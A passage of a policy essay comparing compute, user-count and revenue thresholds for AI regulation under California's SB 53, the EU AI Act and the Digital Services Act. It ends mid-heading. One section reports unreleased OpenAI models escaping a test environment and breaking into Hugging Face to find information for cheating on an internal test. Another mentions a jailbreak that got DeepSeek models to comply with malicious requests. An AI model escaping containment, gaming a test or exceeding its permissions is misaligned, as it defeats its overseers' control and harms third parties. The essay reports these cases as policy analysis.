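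However, counting later training makes it harder for developers to tell early whether they are covered, a factor the California Department of Technology must consider when it reviews the definitions. A developer can predict fairly well how much compute one planned run will use, but it is much harder to predict how much reinforcement learning a model will receive over the next year. A model may therefore start below the threshold and cross it after release.

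### Compute as a first filter

The basic case for compute is that developers can estimate it early, outsiders can check it, and it rises with cost. Early measurement matters most for precautions needed before training ends. For example, developers need strong security during training because a thief has to copy the model only once.

Heim and Koessler note that compute is also harder to manipulate than a score on a particular benchmark, which a developer might lower to avoid regulation without making the model much less capable.

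*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also argues that it makes sense to examine larger models closely even when no existing test shows a problem, because they may unexpectedly gain dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and the ability appeared quite suddenly at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps result from test scoring that gives no credit for nearly right answers, but many real tasks also require exactly the right answer.

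These arguments support using compute to select models for examination, but not to decide what a developer must ultimately do. Heim and Koessler propose tests of dangerous capabilities as a second stage, and would let developers drop early precautions that prove unnecessary. They also think that most AI rules should not depend on compute. A hiring system of any size can discriminate, and a small model can infringe copyright. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) likewise calls compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" and recommends combining them with exemptions, tiered duties and capability tests.

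The EU AI Act follows this approach fairly closely. SB 53 does not let developers contest their coverage or officials add models below the threshold, but its duties are mostly publishing and reporting, so covering a developer unnecessarily imposes less of a burden.

### Objections to compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, published the best-known criticism, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. Developers can improve a model with better data, better algorithms or more compute when it answers questions, and smaller models often outperform larger ones from a few years earlier. Hooker also thinks researchers can predict a model's average error much better than which abilities it will have.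 She recommends thresholds that adjust as the field changes, along with an index of several risk measures. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) similarly warns that more efficient training may make compute-based definitions less relevant to regulators' goals.

Heim and Koessler respond that Hooker overlooks the role of thresholds as a filter, and that any weakening of the link between compute and risk should be gradual. The first point is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because closer review can clear those models, but a much weaker answer to the complaint that thresholds let dangerous models through unexamined. How much this weakness matters depends on how many capable models fall below the thresholds.

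David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that a low threshold covers too much. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley." In November 2026, he added that established companies could absorb the costs of regulation more easily than smaller rivals. EconoTimes notes that 10²⁵ FLOP is about a hundredth of what leading models use.

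Sacks is right that training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP is no longer a sign of a large company. That much computing cost $7 million in 2024. If computing has kept getting cheaper at the same rate, it would now cost about $3 million, which many start-ups could afford. A law that relied on this threshold alone would impose testing, publication and outside evaluation on many of them.

Anthropic's proposal combines training compute with a financial test, which excludes any company that earns $500 million or less from AI and spends $1 billion or less on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* predicts that the June framework will cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. More companies will pass the financial test as the industry grows, which partly supports Sacks's word "eventually," but a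 company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research is not a small developer. The test also weakens his argument about competition, because rivals below its thresholds would bear none of the direct costs.

With the financial test in place, choosing 10²⁵ over 10²⁶ mainly affects how many models each large company has to evaluate. A company might train a $3 million model for a narrow purpose and then spend about as much evaluating it, which would be wasteful if dozens of existing models were at least as capable. But better algorithms are a reason to prefer the lower threshold, and the financial test removes most of the burden on small developers that would otherwise count against it.

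## Whether training compute still tracks risk

There is now some evidence on how many capable models fall below the compute thresholds, but much of it is indirect, and developers publish few compute figures.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some at the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If he is right, the threshold in California's SB 53 misses some models of the kind the law was meant to cover.

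A ceiling for "most" models leaves their actual training compute uncertain. A model below it could have used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under California's threshold, or 9 × 10²⁴, which is also under the EU's. If the figure covers only pre-training, it could be well below the total that counts under SB 53, which includes later training.

Anthropic has an interest in this debate, because evidence that a 10²⁶ threshold misses frontier models helps its case for a federal threshold of 10²⁵, and efficient training looks good to investors. But McCandlish conceded that a state law's main definition leaves out most of the company's own new models, which isn't obviously convenient for Anthropic.

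Older evidence is also consistent with the claim. In February 2025 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. A month later, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* listed the model as one of eight noteworthy examples of the frontier. Three others on the list came from companies that had published enough information to apply the usual formula.

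| Model on the list | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B | 32.5 billion | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek's R1 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Meta's Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

These estimates leave out the reinforcement learning that turned a base model into QwQ-32B or R1, but for R1 it was small. DeepSeek put its cost at $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for the base model. So at least half of the models that California's own experts named in March 2025 were below the threshold that the state adopted in September, and three of them were below the EU's as well. (The experts were using "frontier" loosely. QwQ-32B was very good at mathematics for its size, but it was not the equal of OpenAI's o3, which was also on the list.)

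McCandlish's statement is harder to reconcile with the estimate that leading models now use about 10²⁷ FLOP. If both are right, models of roughly similar ability differ more than tenfold in training compute. Compute would then be a poor way to rank the leading models, even if it still separates them from much weaker ones.

Anthropic still has obligations under SB 53 when it releases a model below the threshold, because a company that has trained even one frontier model remains a frontier developer. But the law requires a transparency report only for frontier models, so a developer can release a new model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP without a report, however capable the model is. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, so the gap matters more for developers that would rather not publish them.

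California's legislators knew about this gap. According to a committee analysis from the California Assembly (2025), they narrowed SB 53 to satisfy opponents, partly by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions by regulation. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the final text, which includes a finding that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require further legislation.

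Capability is also only part of risk. The Carnegie Endowment points out that DeepSeek's models fell below the California threshold in 2025, even though the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, had found them much easier to misuse than comparable American models. When the center used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

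Those results don't show that DeepSeek's models were more dangerous overall, because a model that agrees to help with an attack but isn't good at it may do less harm than a more capable model that usually refuses. But nobody could have predicted an 86-point difference in compliance from training compute, which indicates something about a model's capabilities but almost nothing about its safeguards.

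### The Hugging Face incident

The best-known AI safety incident of 2026 is probably not more evidence against the compute threshold, although it looks like it. In July, unreleased research models that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from a secure testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the models were looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal test. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Holtzclaw, 2026) reports that the company found 700 of its evaluation agents had been acting without human direction.

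SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury (Future of Privacy Forum). Yet the state said this incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The reporting threshold concerns what happened, and the statute recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

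- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (its learned parameters), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materializes and does harm
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

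OpenAI lost control of its models, but there were no reports that anyone was hurt or that the harm came close to the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage that define a catastrophic risk. The deception clause is harder to rule out because the models did get around OpenAI's controls. But breaking out of a test environment is not necessarily deception, and officials would also have had to find a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The most likely obstacle was therefore the requirement of death or bodily injury. The state's statement is consistent with this, but doesn't by itself prove which clause officials relied on.

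California's response also focuses on the definition of an incident rather than on compute. In November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The Governor's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists expanded incident reporting among the report's recommendations, but not a lower compute threshold. In August, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to require companies to monitor models for break-ins and similar behavior during training and testing.

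If the injury requirement was decisive, lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, or even to zero, would not have made the incident reportable. The compute threshold determines which models the law covers, but their developers must report only what meets the law's definition of an incident, so a law can cover the right models and still not require a report of a break-in. California eventually sued OpenAI over the incident under its Unfair Competition Law, a general statute on business practices that has no compute threshold.

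The narrow definition affects the debate over compute indirectly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and argues that California still needs to make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. Complete incident reports would be one of the few ways to find out whether models above 10²⁶ FLOP cause more trouble than models below it.

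### More capability from each operation

Capable models can fall below a fixed compute threshold mainly because training algorithms have become more efficient. An operation in a well-designed training run yields more capability than one in an older run, just as a gram of fentanyl contains more doses than a gram of heroin.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, provides the most widely used estimate of how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen. They collected more than 200 results on standard tests of predicting text, from language models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a formula that separates the benefit of more compute and data from the benefit of a later publication date. The compute needed for a given score halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

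Researchers often round this to a threefold gain a year. At that rate, the compute needed to match a model trained today with *C*₀ operations is, after *t* years,

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / 3ᵗ.

If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train now would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. After log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years, it would take 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer could match the original model without crossing the EU threshold. That date varies widely across the confidence interval for the rate of decline.

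| Compute needed halves every | Gain per year | Needed after one year to match 10²⁶ | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 years |
| 7.6 months | 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 years |
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 years |

The original GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by outside estimates. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a sixth as much, and scored higher on widely used tests of knowledge and mathematics. Between the two, training compute fell about 2.7-fold a year. The real efficiency gain was presumably larger, since V3 was the better model. This is only a rough check, because one pair of models can't establish a trend.

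Later studies have revised the estimate both up and down. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many tests of ability on one scale and finds faster efficiency gains than earlier work did, though the results are broadly consistent. Performance on these tests is closer to what a regulator cares about than success at predicting text, but it still doesn't measure danger.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, gives reason to doubt that better algorithms have helped small models as much as large ones. Earlier work implied a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations of those years in small experiments and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that innovations they had not tested added less than another tenfold. Most of the rest came from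 changes that help more as models get larger, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

If that is right, the threefold rate doesn't hold for runs of every size. Large companies would get most of the benefit, and a small company would fall further behind them than the formula implies. That makes it somewhat less likely that dangerous models will soon appear at 10²³ or 10²⁴ FLOP. It is less reassuring about a large company training just below 10²⁶, the case McCandlish described. The switch to the transformer also happened only once, so the average rate over that decade may not hold for the next few years.

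### Distillation and specialized models

Distillation can reduce the training compute needed for a given capability much faster than the average trend, because the smaller model is trained on a larger model's outputs and doesn't have to develop the same skills independently. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a comparison of two ways to train a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, tested on problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the model brought its score to 47%. Training it instead on about 800,000 examples produced with the larger R1 brought its score to 72.6%, close to R1's 79.8%.

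If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens each and the student went through them twice, the formula puts the extra training at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute Alibaba had used to train the base model. A training threshold can't detect an increase that small. But mathematics suits distillation unusually well, and a student that comes close to its teacher on competition problems may be much weaker on other tasks.

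A general compute threshold can also miss narrow models. President Biden's order set a much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for biological models, and two models released since 2023 suggest that this was right. ESM3, a protein model from EvolutionaryScale, used 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners, used about 2 × 10²⁴. Both would have easily crossed the biological threshold, but they used only 1% to 2% of the compute needed to reach the general one.

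In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues reported using Evo models to design complete genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the viruses worked in the laboratory. Such viruses don't infect people, and Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. But the experiment showed that a model trained with far less than 10²⁶ FLOP can design a working viral genome.

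California's SB 53 would probably not cover biology models, whatever its compute threshold. It applies only to foundation models, which it defines as trained on broad data and designed for general use, so a biology model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP might still fall outside it. The EU's duties for systemic risk likewise apply only to general-purpose models. Lowering a general compute threshold would therefore not replace a separate rule for biology models.

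### Computing spent when a model is used

A model can also become more capable after training by reasoning longer about each question, or by making many attempts and keeping the best one. *Beyond Training* notes that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked US order mentioned the computing used this way. It also lists "scaffolding" as a source of capability that training compute totals leave out. Scaffolding is the software that lets a model use tools, remember earlier steps and work as an agent.

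Repeated attempts can greatly improve a model's results. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues gave models many tries at fixing real software bugs. A DeepSeek coding model solved 15.9% of the problems with one try each. With 250 tries each, it produced at least one fix that passed the automatic tests for 56% of them. The best system at the time, which used stronger models, solved 43% with one try. By the usual formula, training the DeepSeek model took only about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

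If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success, the chance of solving a problem within *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If the model had a 15.9% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it would solve practically all of them within 250 attempts. It actually solved 56%, which shows that the problems varied widely in difficulty and that many were nearly impossible for this model even with repeated attempts. Repetition helps when a model has an ability but uses it unreliably, and helps much less when the ability is missing.

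Repeated attempts help most when there is a quick way to tell good answers from bad ones. Tests provide this for software, and many attacks on computers are quick to check because an intruder either gets in or doesn't. Nobody can check the design of a biological weapon so quickly, so extra attempts probably increase that risk less.

*Beyond Training* suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training FLOP in a model that answers in a single pass may require only 10²⁴ in one that does more work per question. The paper gives no measurement to support that hundredfold saving, and the bug-fixing results suggest that the saving varies widely between tasks. Still, doing more work per question almost certainly reduces the training compute needed for a given capability.

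Adding this computing to the legal total wouldn't help much. At 2 operations per parameter for each token, 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each by a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B come to

2 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × 10⁷ ≈ 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

about a five-millionth of what Meta spent on training. A user can therefore buy a large gain on one task with an amount that no threshold would notice. If a law added up all such use instead, the total would mostly measure how many customers a model has. A harmless homework helper with millions of users would rank above a powerful model that its developer runs privately.

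### More models above a fixed line

Cheaper hardware and bigger budgets push more models above a compute threshold, even as better algorithms let some capable models fall below it. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that keeps the main public database of AI models, had identified more than 30 models from 12 developers above 10²⁵ FLOP. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it was the only one.

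Two forecasts from 2025 extend the trend. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning projected how much compute developers would use for training, then divided that total among models of different sizes according to past patterns. Epoch AI made its own projection for notable models.

| Forecast | Threshold | Number of models above it |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁵ | 103–306 by the end of 2028 |
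| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁶ | 45–148 by the end of 2028 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | 10 by 2026, over 200 by 2030 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals. Their forecast for 10²⁶ is fairly consistent with Epoch AI's. If Epoch AI's count grew at a steady rate, it would reach about 45 by 2028, at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range. Both forecasts assume that developers will keep sharply increasing the compute they use. McCandlish's statement is a reason to think the true number above 10²⁶ could be on the low side, because companies that can reach the frontier with less compute have less reason to exceed 10²⁶.

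Growing budgets bring developers to a compute threshold faster than falling prices do. A developer that spent $2 million on computing for its largest run in 2024 needed 3.5 times as much computing to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which cost about $7 million that year. If it never raised its budget and only hardware improved, it would reach the threshold in about four years. If its computing grew fourfold a year, as it does for the largest models, it would get there in 11 months.

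The law firm Orrick warns clients in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that a fixed definition could cover more and more developers, and that California may not update it in time. Erben and colleagues, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, had the same concern about the EU threshold and recommended raising it to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically.

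That proposal would reduce the burden on the EU's regulators but worsen under-inclusion. If McCandlish is right, a European threshold of 10²⁶ would no longer automatically cover most of the Claude models released in 2026, and the Commission would have to designate them one by one.

A training-compute threshold would have to fall by a factor of three each year to keep covering models with today's abilities, but rise by a factor of four each year to keep covering only the largest training runs.

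| Years from now | Threshold that follows a fixed ability | Threshold that follows the largest runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 12 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 144 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.4 × 10²⁷ | 1,728 |

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A government worried about a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, should want it to fall, at least until defenses improve, while one that mainly wants to examine models with new and unknown abilities should want it to rise. A fixed threshold is predictable but serves neither purpose for long.

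### Direct evidence on compute and danger

Researchers have measured the link between compute and capability in detail, but very little published work examines whether models trained with more compute show more dangerous abilities in tests. Apparently none compares compute with rates of real incidents.

The closest study is probably *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues. They compared dozens of language models on many safety tests and found that many scores rose or fell with general ability and training compute. More capable models generally did better on a test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, which supports the case for compute thresholds. But answering multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects is much easier than helping someone cause a disaster, and some of the other safety scores had little to do with capability.

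A correlation across all models is also weak evidence about the models near a threshold. The models in such studies can differ a thousandfold in training compute, so the largest would be expected to know more than the smallest. A regulator choosing between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ needs to know whether models in the upper half of that range are more dangerous than models in the lower half. If equally capable models can differ tenfold in compute, those in the upper half may be only slightly more dangerous.

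Better studies would face two obstacles. Most leading companies no longer publish their training compute, so researchers must rely on outside estimates, which can easily be off by a factor of two or more. Companies and government institutes also test the largest models most thoroughly, so if they find more dangerous abilities in those models, the extra testing may be part of the reason.

Incidents are even harder to interpret because they depend on how many people use a model, what tools it has and how well its developer contains it. The Hugging Face break-in involved hundreds of agents that had a way out of their test environment. The same models might have done nothing remarkable in a more secure environment.

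### Whether a leaky filter is good enough

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this. *The California Report* calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommends that governments be able to change both the number and what it measures. *Beyond Training*, despite its criticism, considers training compute useful for initial screening. The Reason Foundation thinks SB 53's definition of a frontier model could be better but values its clear and narrow scope.

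In their best argument, Pilz and colleagues expect the companies with the most computing power to reach new abilities first, even as older abilities spread to everyone else. A filter that catches the largest models would give governments early warning of each new danger and time to prepare before smaller developers catch up. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would be about two years behind.

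Events at OpenAI offer some support for this. In August 2026 the company said that its upcoming Astra model had crossed an internal safety threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. It paused some work on the model until it had stronger security. The warning came from one of the largest developers, as Pilz and colleagues would predict. But it was based on a judgment about what the model could do rather than on its training compute, and it helps others only if someone acts on it within those two years.

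McCandlish's statement weakens the argument from timing. If some frontier models use less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a new ability could first appear in a model the filter misses. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would leave more room for error and would probably still catch most models from the leading companies.

Defenders of compute thresholds usually argue that a threshold may miss some risky models if it places a light burden on developers and is regularly adjusted. California's threshold does place a light burden on developers, which is an argument for lowering it. But nobody has adjusted it, and only the legislature can. The European Commission can adjust its threshold more freely, though the EU's duties are heavier and its lower threshold already covers many more models.

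California's first review of its definition is due in January 2027, more than three years after the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold entered US policy in October 2023. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer could by then achieve with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP what would have required 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023.

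## Counting users and revenue

California's SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers that exceed both the compute threshold and $500 million in annual revenue. Several other laws that apply to AI count users. User counts and revenue have an advantage over FLOP because more efficient training doesn't directly change them, but neither measures hazard, the harm a system can do to each person it reaches. A user count measures exposure, the number of people a system reaches, and revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance.

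Suppose one service has 50 million users and seriously harms one in a million of them each month, which is 50 people. Another has 5 million users and harms one in 10,000, which is 500 people. A threshold of 45 million users covers only the first service.

### The main tests

| Law | What it counts | Threshold | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Average monthly users in the EU over six months | 45 million | Risk assessments, audits, data access for researchers |
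| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Registered business users in the EU | 10,000 | Presumption that a model has a high impact on the market |
| SB 53 (California) | Gross revenue in the previous year | Over $500 million | Published plan for managing catastrophic risk |
| AI Transparency Act (California) | Monthly visitors or users | Over 1 million | Labels for AI-generated media and a free tool to detect it |
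| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | Average daily users in Korea | 1 million | A foreign company must appoint a Korean representative |

The Korean figure comes from the decree that implements the act. A foreign company also needs a representative if it had 1 trillion won in total revenue the year before, or 10 billion won from AI services.

The AI Act's figure of 10,000 business users has less effect than the others. Annex XIII lists the criteria that the European Commission uses to designate models below the compute threshold. Reaching the figure settles only the market-reach criterion, which the Commission weighs with others such as test results and the size of the training data. A business user may also be a two-person shop or a company that builds the model into an app for millions of people.

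Daily and monthly counts are hard to compare. A service with 1 million daily users has 1 million monthly users if the same people return every day, and about 30 million if nobody returns.

### ChatGPT and the 45 million threshold

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, applies its strictest duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it responds to users' prompts, including by searching the web. These duties apply to ChatGPT from January 2027.

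By OpenAI's own count, the number of monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function rose very quickly. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives 11.2 million in October 2024 and an average of 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives averages of 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025 and 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026. The last figure equals about 41% of the EU's population.

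Averaging over six months makes the count lag behind the current audience of a fast-growing service. If ChatGPT search grew at a steady rate from October 2024 to September 2025, it had about 60 million users in March 2025 alone, while the published average was still below the 45 million threshold. On that assumption, the additional duties will start almost two years after the audience passed the threshold.

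The count also leaves out much of what people do with ChatGPT. According to Matheson's *European Commission publishes guidance on DSA requirement to publish user numbers*, the Commission's guidance counts people as users of a search engine only if they have submitted a query and seen indexed content. Someone who spends an hour asking ChatGPT about a medical problem adds nothing to the total if the model never searches the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that it is not yet clear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. They think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function's risks anyway, as a system related to search.

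### Who counts as a user

Zalando, an online fashion shop, sells its own goods alongside those of other companies. Only the other companies' listings make it an online platform under the DSA. More than 83 million people used the site each month, but Zalando argued that only about 30 million of them counted, based on the value of the other companies' sales. The Commission counted all 83 million, and the General Court of the European Union upheld that decision in September 2025 (*The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal*, 2025).

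The law counts people exposed to other companies' information, even if they buy nothing. When Zalando and a partner sold the same product, shoppers saw a single page and learned who was selling it only after choosing details such as size. Zalando couldn't tell which visitors had seen partners' information, so the Commission could treat all of them as exposed.

A rough calculation also suggests that 30 million, about 36% of 83 million, was too low. If 36% of product pages belonged to partners and shoppers chose pages at random, someone who viewed two pages would have a 59% chance of seeing at least one from a partner. That would be 49 million people, which is above the threshold.

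Zalando appealed to the EU's highest court in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*.

The General Court left companies considerable freedom in how they count users. Garot (2026), in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, explains that companies can't exclude people for not registering, not buying anything or refusing cookies, but they can exclude accidental visits. The shortest visit that counts may be from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service. Companies should avoid counting anyone twice, although they may not legally track people to do so. The court accepted that some companies would overestimate their audience, because designation depends only on whether a service reaches the threshold, whereas underestimating would defeat the purpose of the law.

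That reasoning is sound for a service with 83 million users, but the counting method matters a lot near the threshold. On a July 2026 list from the European Commission, LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users, 0.4% above the threshold. It also reports 132.5 million logged-out visits, and nobody can tell how many people those visits represent without knowing how often each person came back.

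Overcounting users also costs designated services money, because the Commission charges them an annual fee in proportion to their user numbers. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and in 2025 the General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had not set out its counting method in the proper kind of legal act. The Commission has appealed. The DSA (Council of the European Union, 2022) also calls for a ceiling on the fee based on the provider's economic capacity, which the law sets at 0.05% of worldwide net income. A company that makes no profit therefore pays nothing, however many users it has.

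### Audience and danger

Zalando also argued that user numbers are the wrong way to identify dangerous platforms. According to A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025), the court replied that a marketplace can expose a large part of the population to dangerous or illegal products.

Amazon made the same argument in its own case (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). It claimed that illegal products are more likely on small marketplaces, because large ones protect their reputations, and that dangerous products don't spread faster on a site with more users. The General Court replied that Amazon had offered no evidence about the speed of spread, and that a larger audience means more people can obtain the products. The point about audience size is a good argument about exposure, but it doesn't rule out that each visit to a smaller site is more dangerous.

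Amazon also proposed judging platforms by qualitative criteria. The Commission had considered this when it drafted the law, but had concluded that deciding case by case would be slower, more expensive and less predictable. Amazon did not dispute that it would take longer and cost more. The court rejected the challenge, but it asked only whether the legislature's choice was "manifestly inappropriate," a test that a fairly poor proxy could pass.

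User numbers on the Commission's list are only loosely related to risk. Wikipedia reports 151.1 million monthly users and TikTok 135.9 million, though few people would consider Wikipedia the greater risk. By late July 2026 the Commission had fined AliExpress €550 million, Temu €200 million and X €120 million. The list shows no enforcement step against Wikipedia after its designation, although it had twice as many users as Temu. Officials evidently use the count as a filter and rely on other evidence to decide which services to investigate.

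The Commission doesn't supervise services below the threshold as closely. It must end a designation after a service spends a full year below 45 million users, according to the rule reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*. Stripchat, a site for live sexual video, lost its designation in May 2025. National authorities still supervise it under the DSA's general rules, but a smaller audience doesn't make the site safer for a child who visits it.

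### How $100 million became $500 million

In early July 2025, SB 53 defined a large developer by training compute alone. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, proposed adding a $100 million revenue test to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September the figure was $500 million. A second analysis by the committee lists the increase among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Neither analysis bases either number on evidence about risk.

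A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue has to publish only basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. One with $600 million must also publish its plan for managing catastrophic risk and summarize its risk assessments, even if the two companies' models are equally capable.

Legislators had considered whether smaller companies could be dangerous. Under the July draft, if the attorney general found that developers with fewer resources might create substantial catastrophic risk, he had to send the legislature a proposal for managing it, but he could not add them to the definition himself. The September version dropped the requirement to send a proposal.

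The final definition, which the California Department of Technology quotes, combines the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. Including affiliates stops a company from avoiding the test by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. But because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a developer whose revenue for the year passes $500 million in February doesn't enter the higher tier until the following January.

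Revenue can also be a poor measure of resources. In 2025 Safe Superintelligence, a company co-founded by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, raised about $2 billion without a product for sale. Such a company could easily afford a risk assessment but has little or no revenue. The alternative test in Anthropic's federal proposal, more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development, would cover companies like this once they spent that much.

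### Systems with few users or none

A user threshold would miss models that only their developer uses, however capable they are, such as the unreleased OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. SB 53 covers some internal use because its thresholds are based on compute and revenue. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The July 2025 draft would have required them to publish the assessments, but the final law keeps the summaries confidential.

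Counting users is also a poor way to measure severity when the victims are other people. A social network mostly affects its users, but a biological weapon would harm people who had never used the model that helped design it. A larger group of users is somewhat more likely to include someone who wants to build such a weapon, but that person wouldn't choose a model at random, and might prefer a little-used model with weak safeguards to a popular one with strong safeguards.

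AI agents make the number of users a weaker measure of activity. A customer who directs hundreds of agents around the clock counts as one user, as does a customer who asks for a recipe once a month. Agents can also inflate the user counts of the sites they visit. The Commission's guidance lets companies exclude bots that they have the technical means to identify. If 40 million people visit an online shop each month and it mistakes agents for another 8 million, its count is 48 million, which is above the DSA threshold of 45 million.

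Removing every agent from the count would cause a different error. If an agent buys a dangerous toy for someone who never opens the shop's website, the toy still reaches that person's home. A count of human visitors would miss that person, and the undercount will grow as more people shop through agents.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be the hardest case. A small company can release one, earn almost nothing from it and not know how many people use it. Someone who runs a downloaded copy doesn't have to register with the developer, so a count of registered users, like the one in Annex XIII, can miss most of the model's use. Counting downloads wouldn't help much, because one copy may sit unused while another serves a hosting company's million customers.

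### Where audience and revenue are good tests

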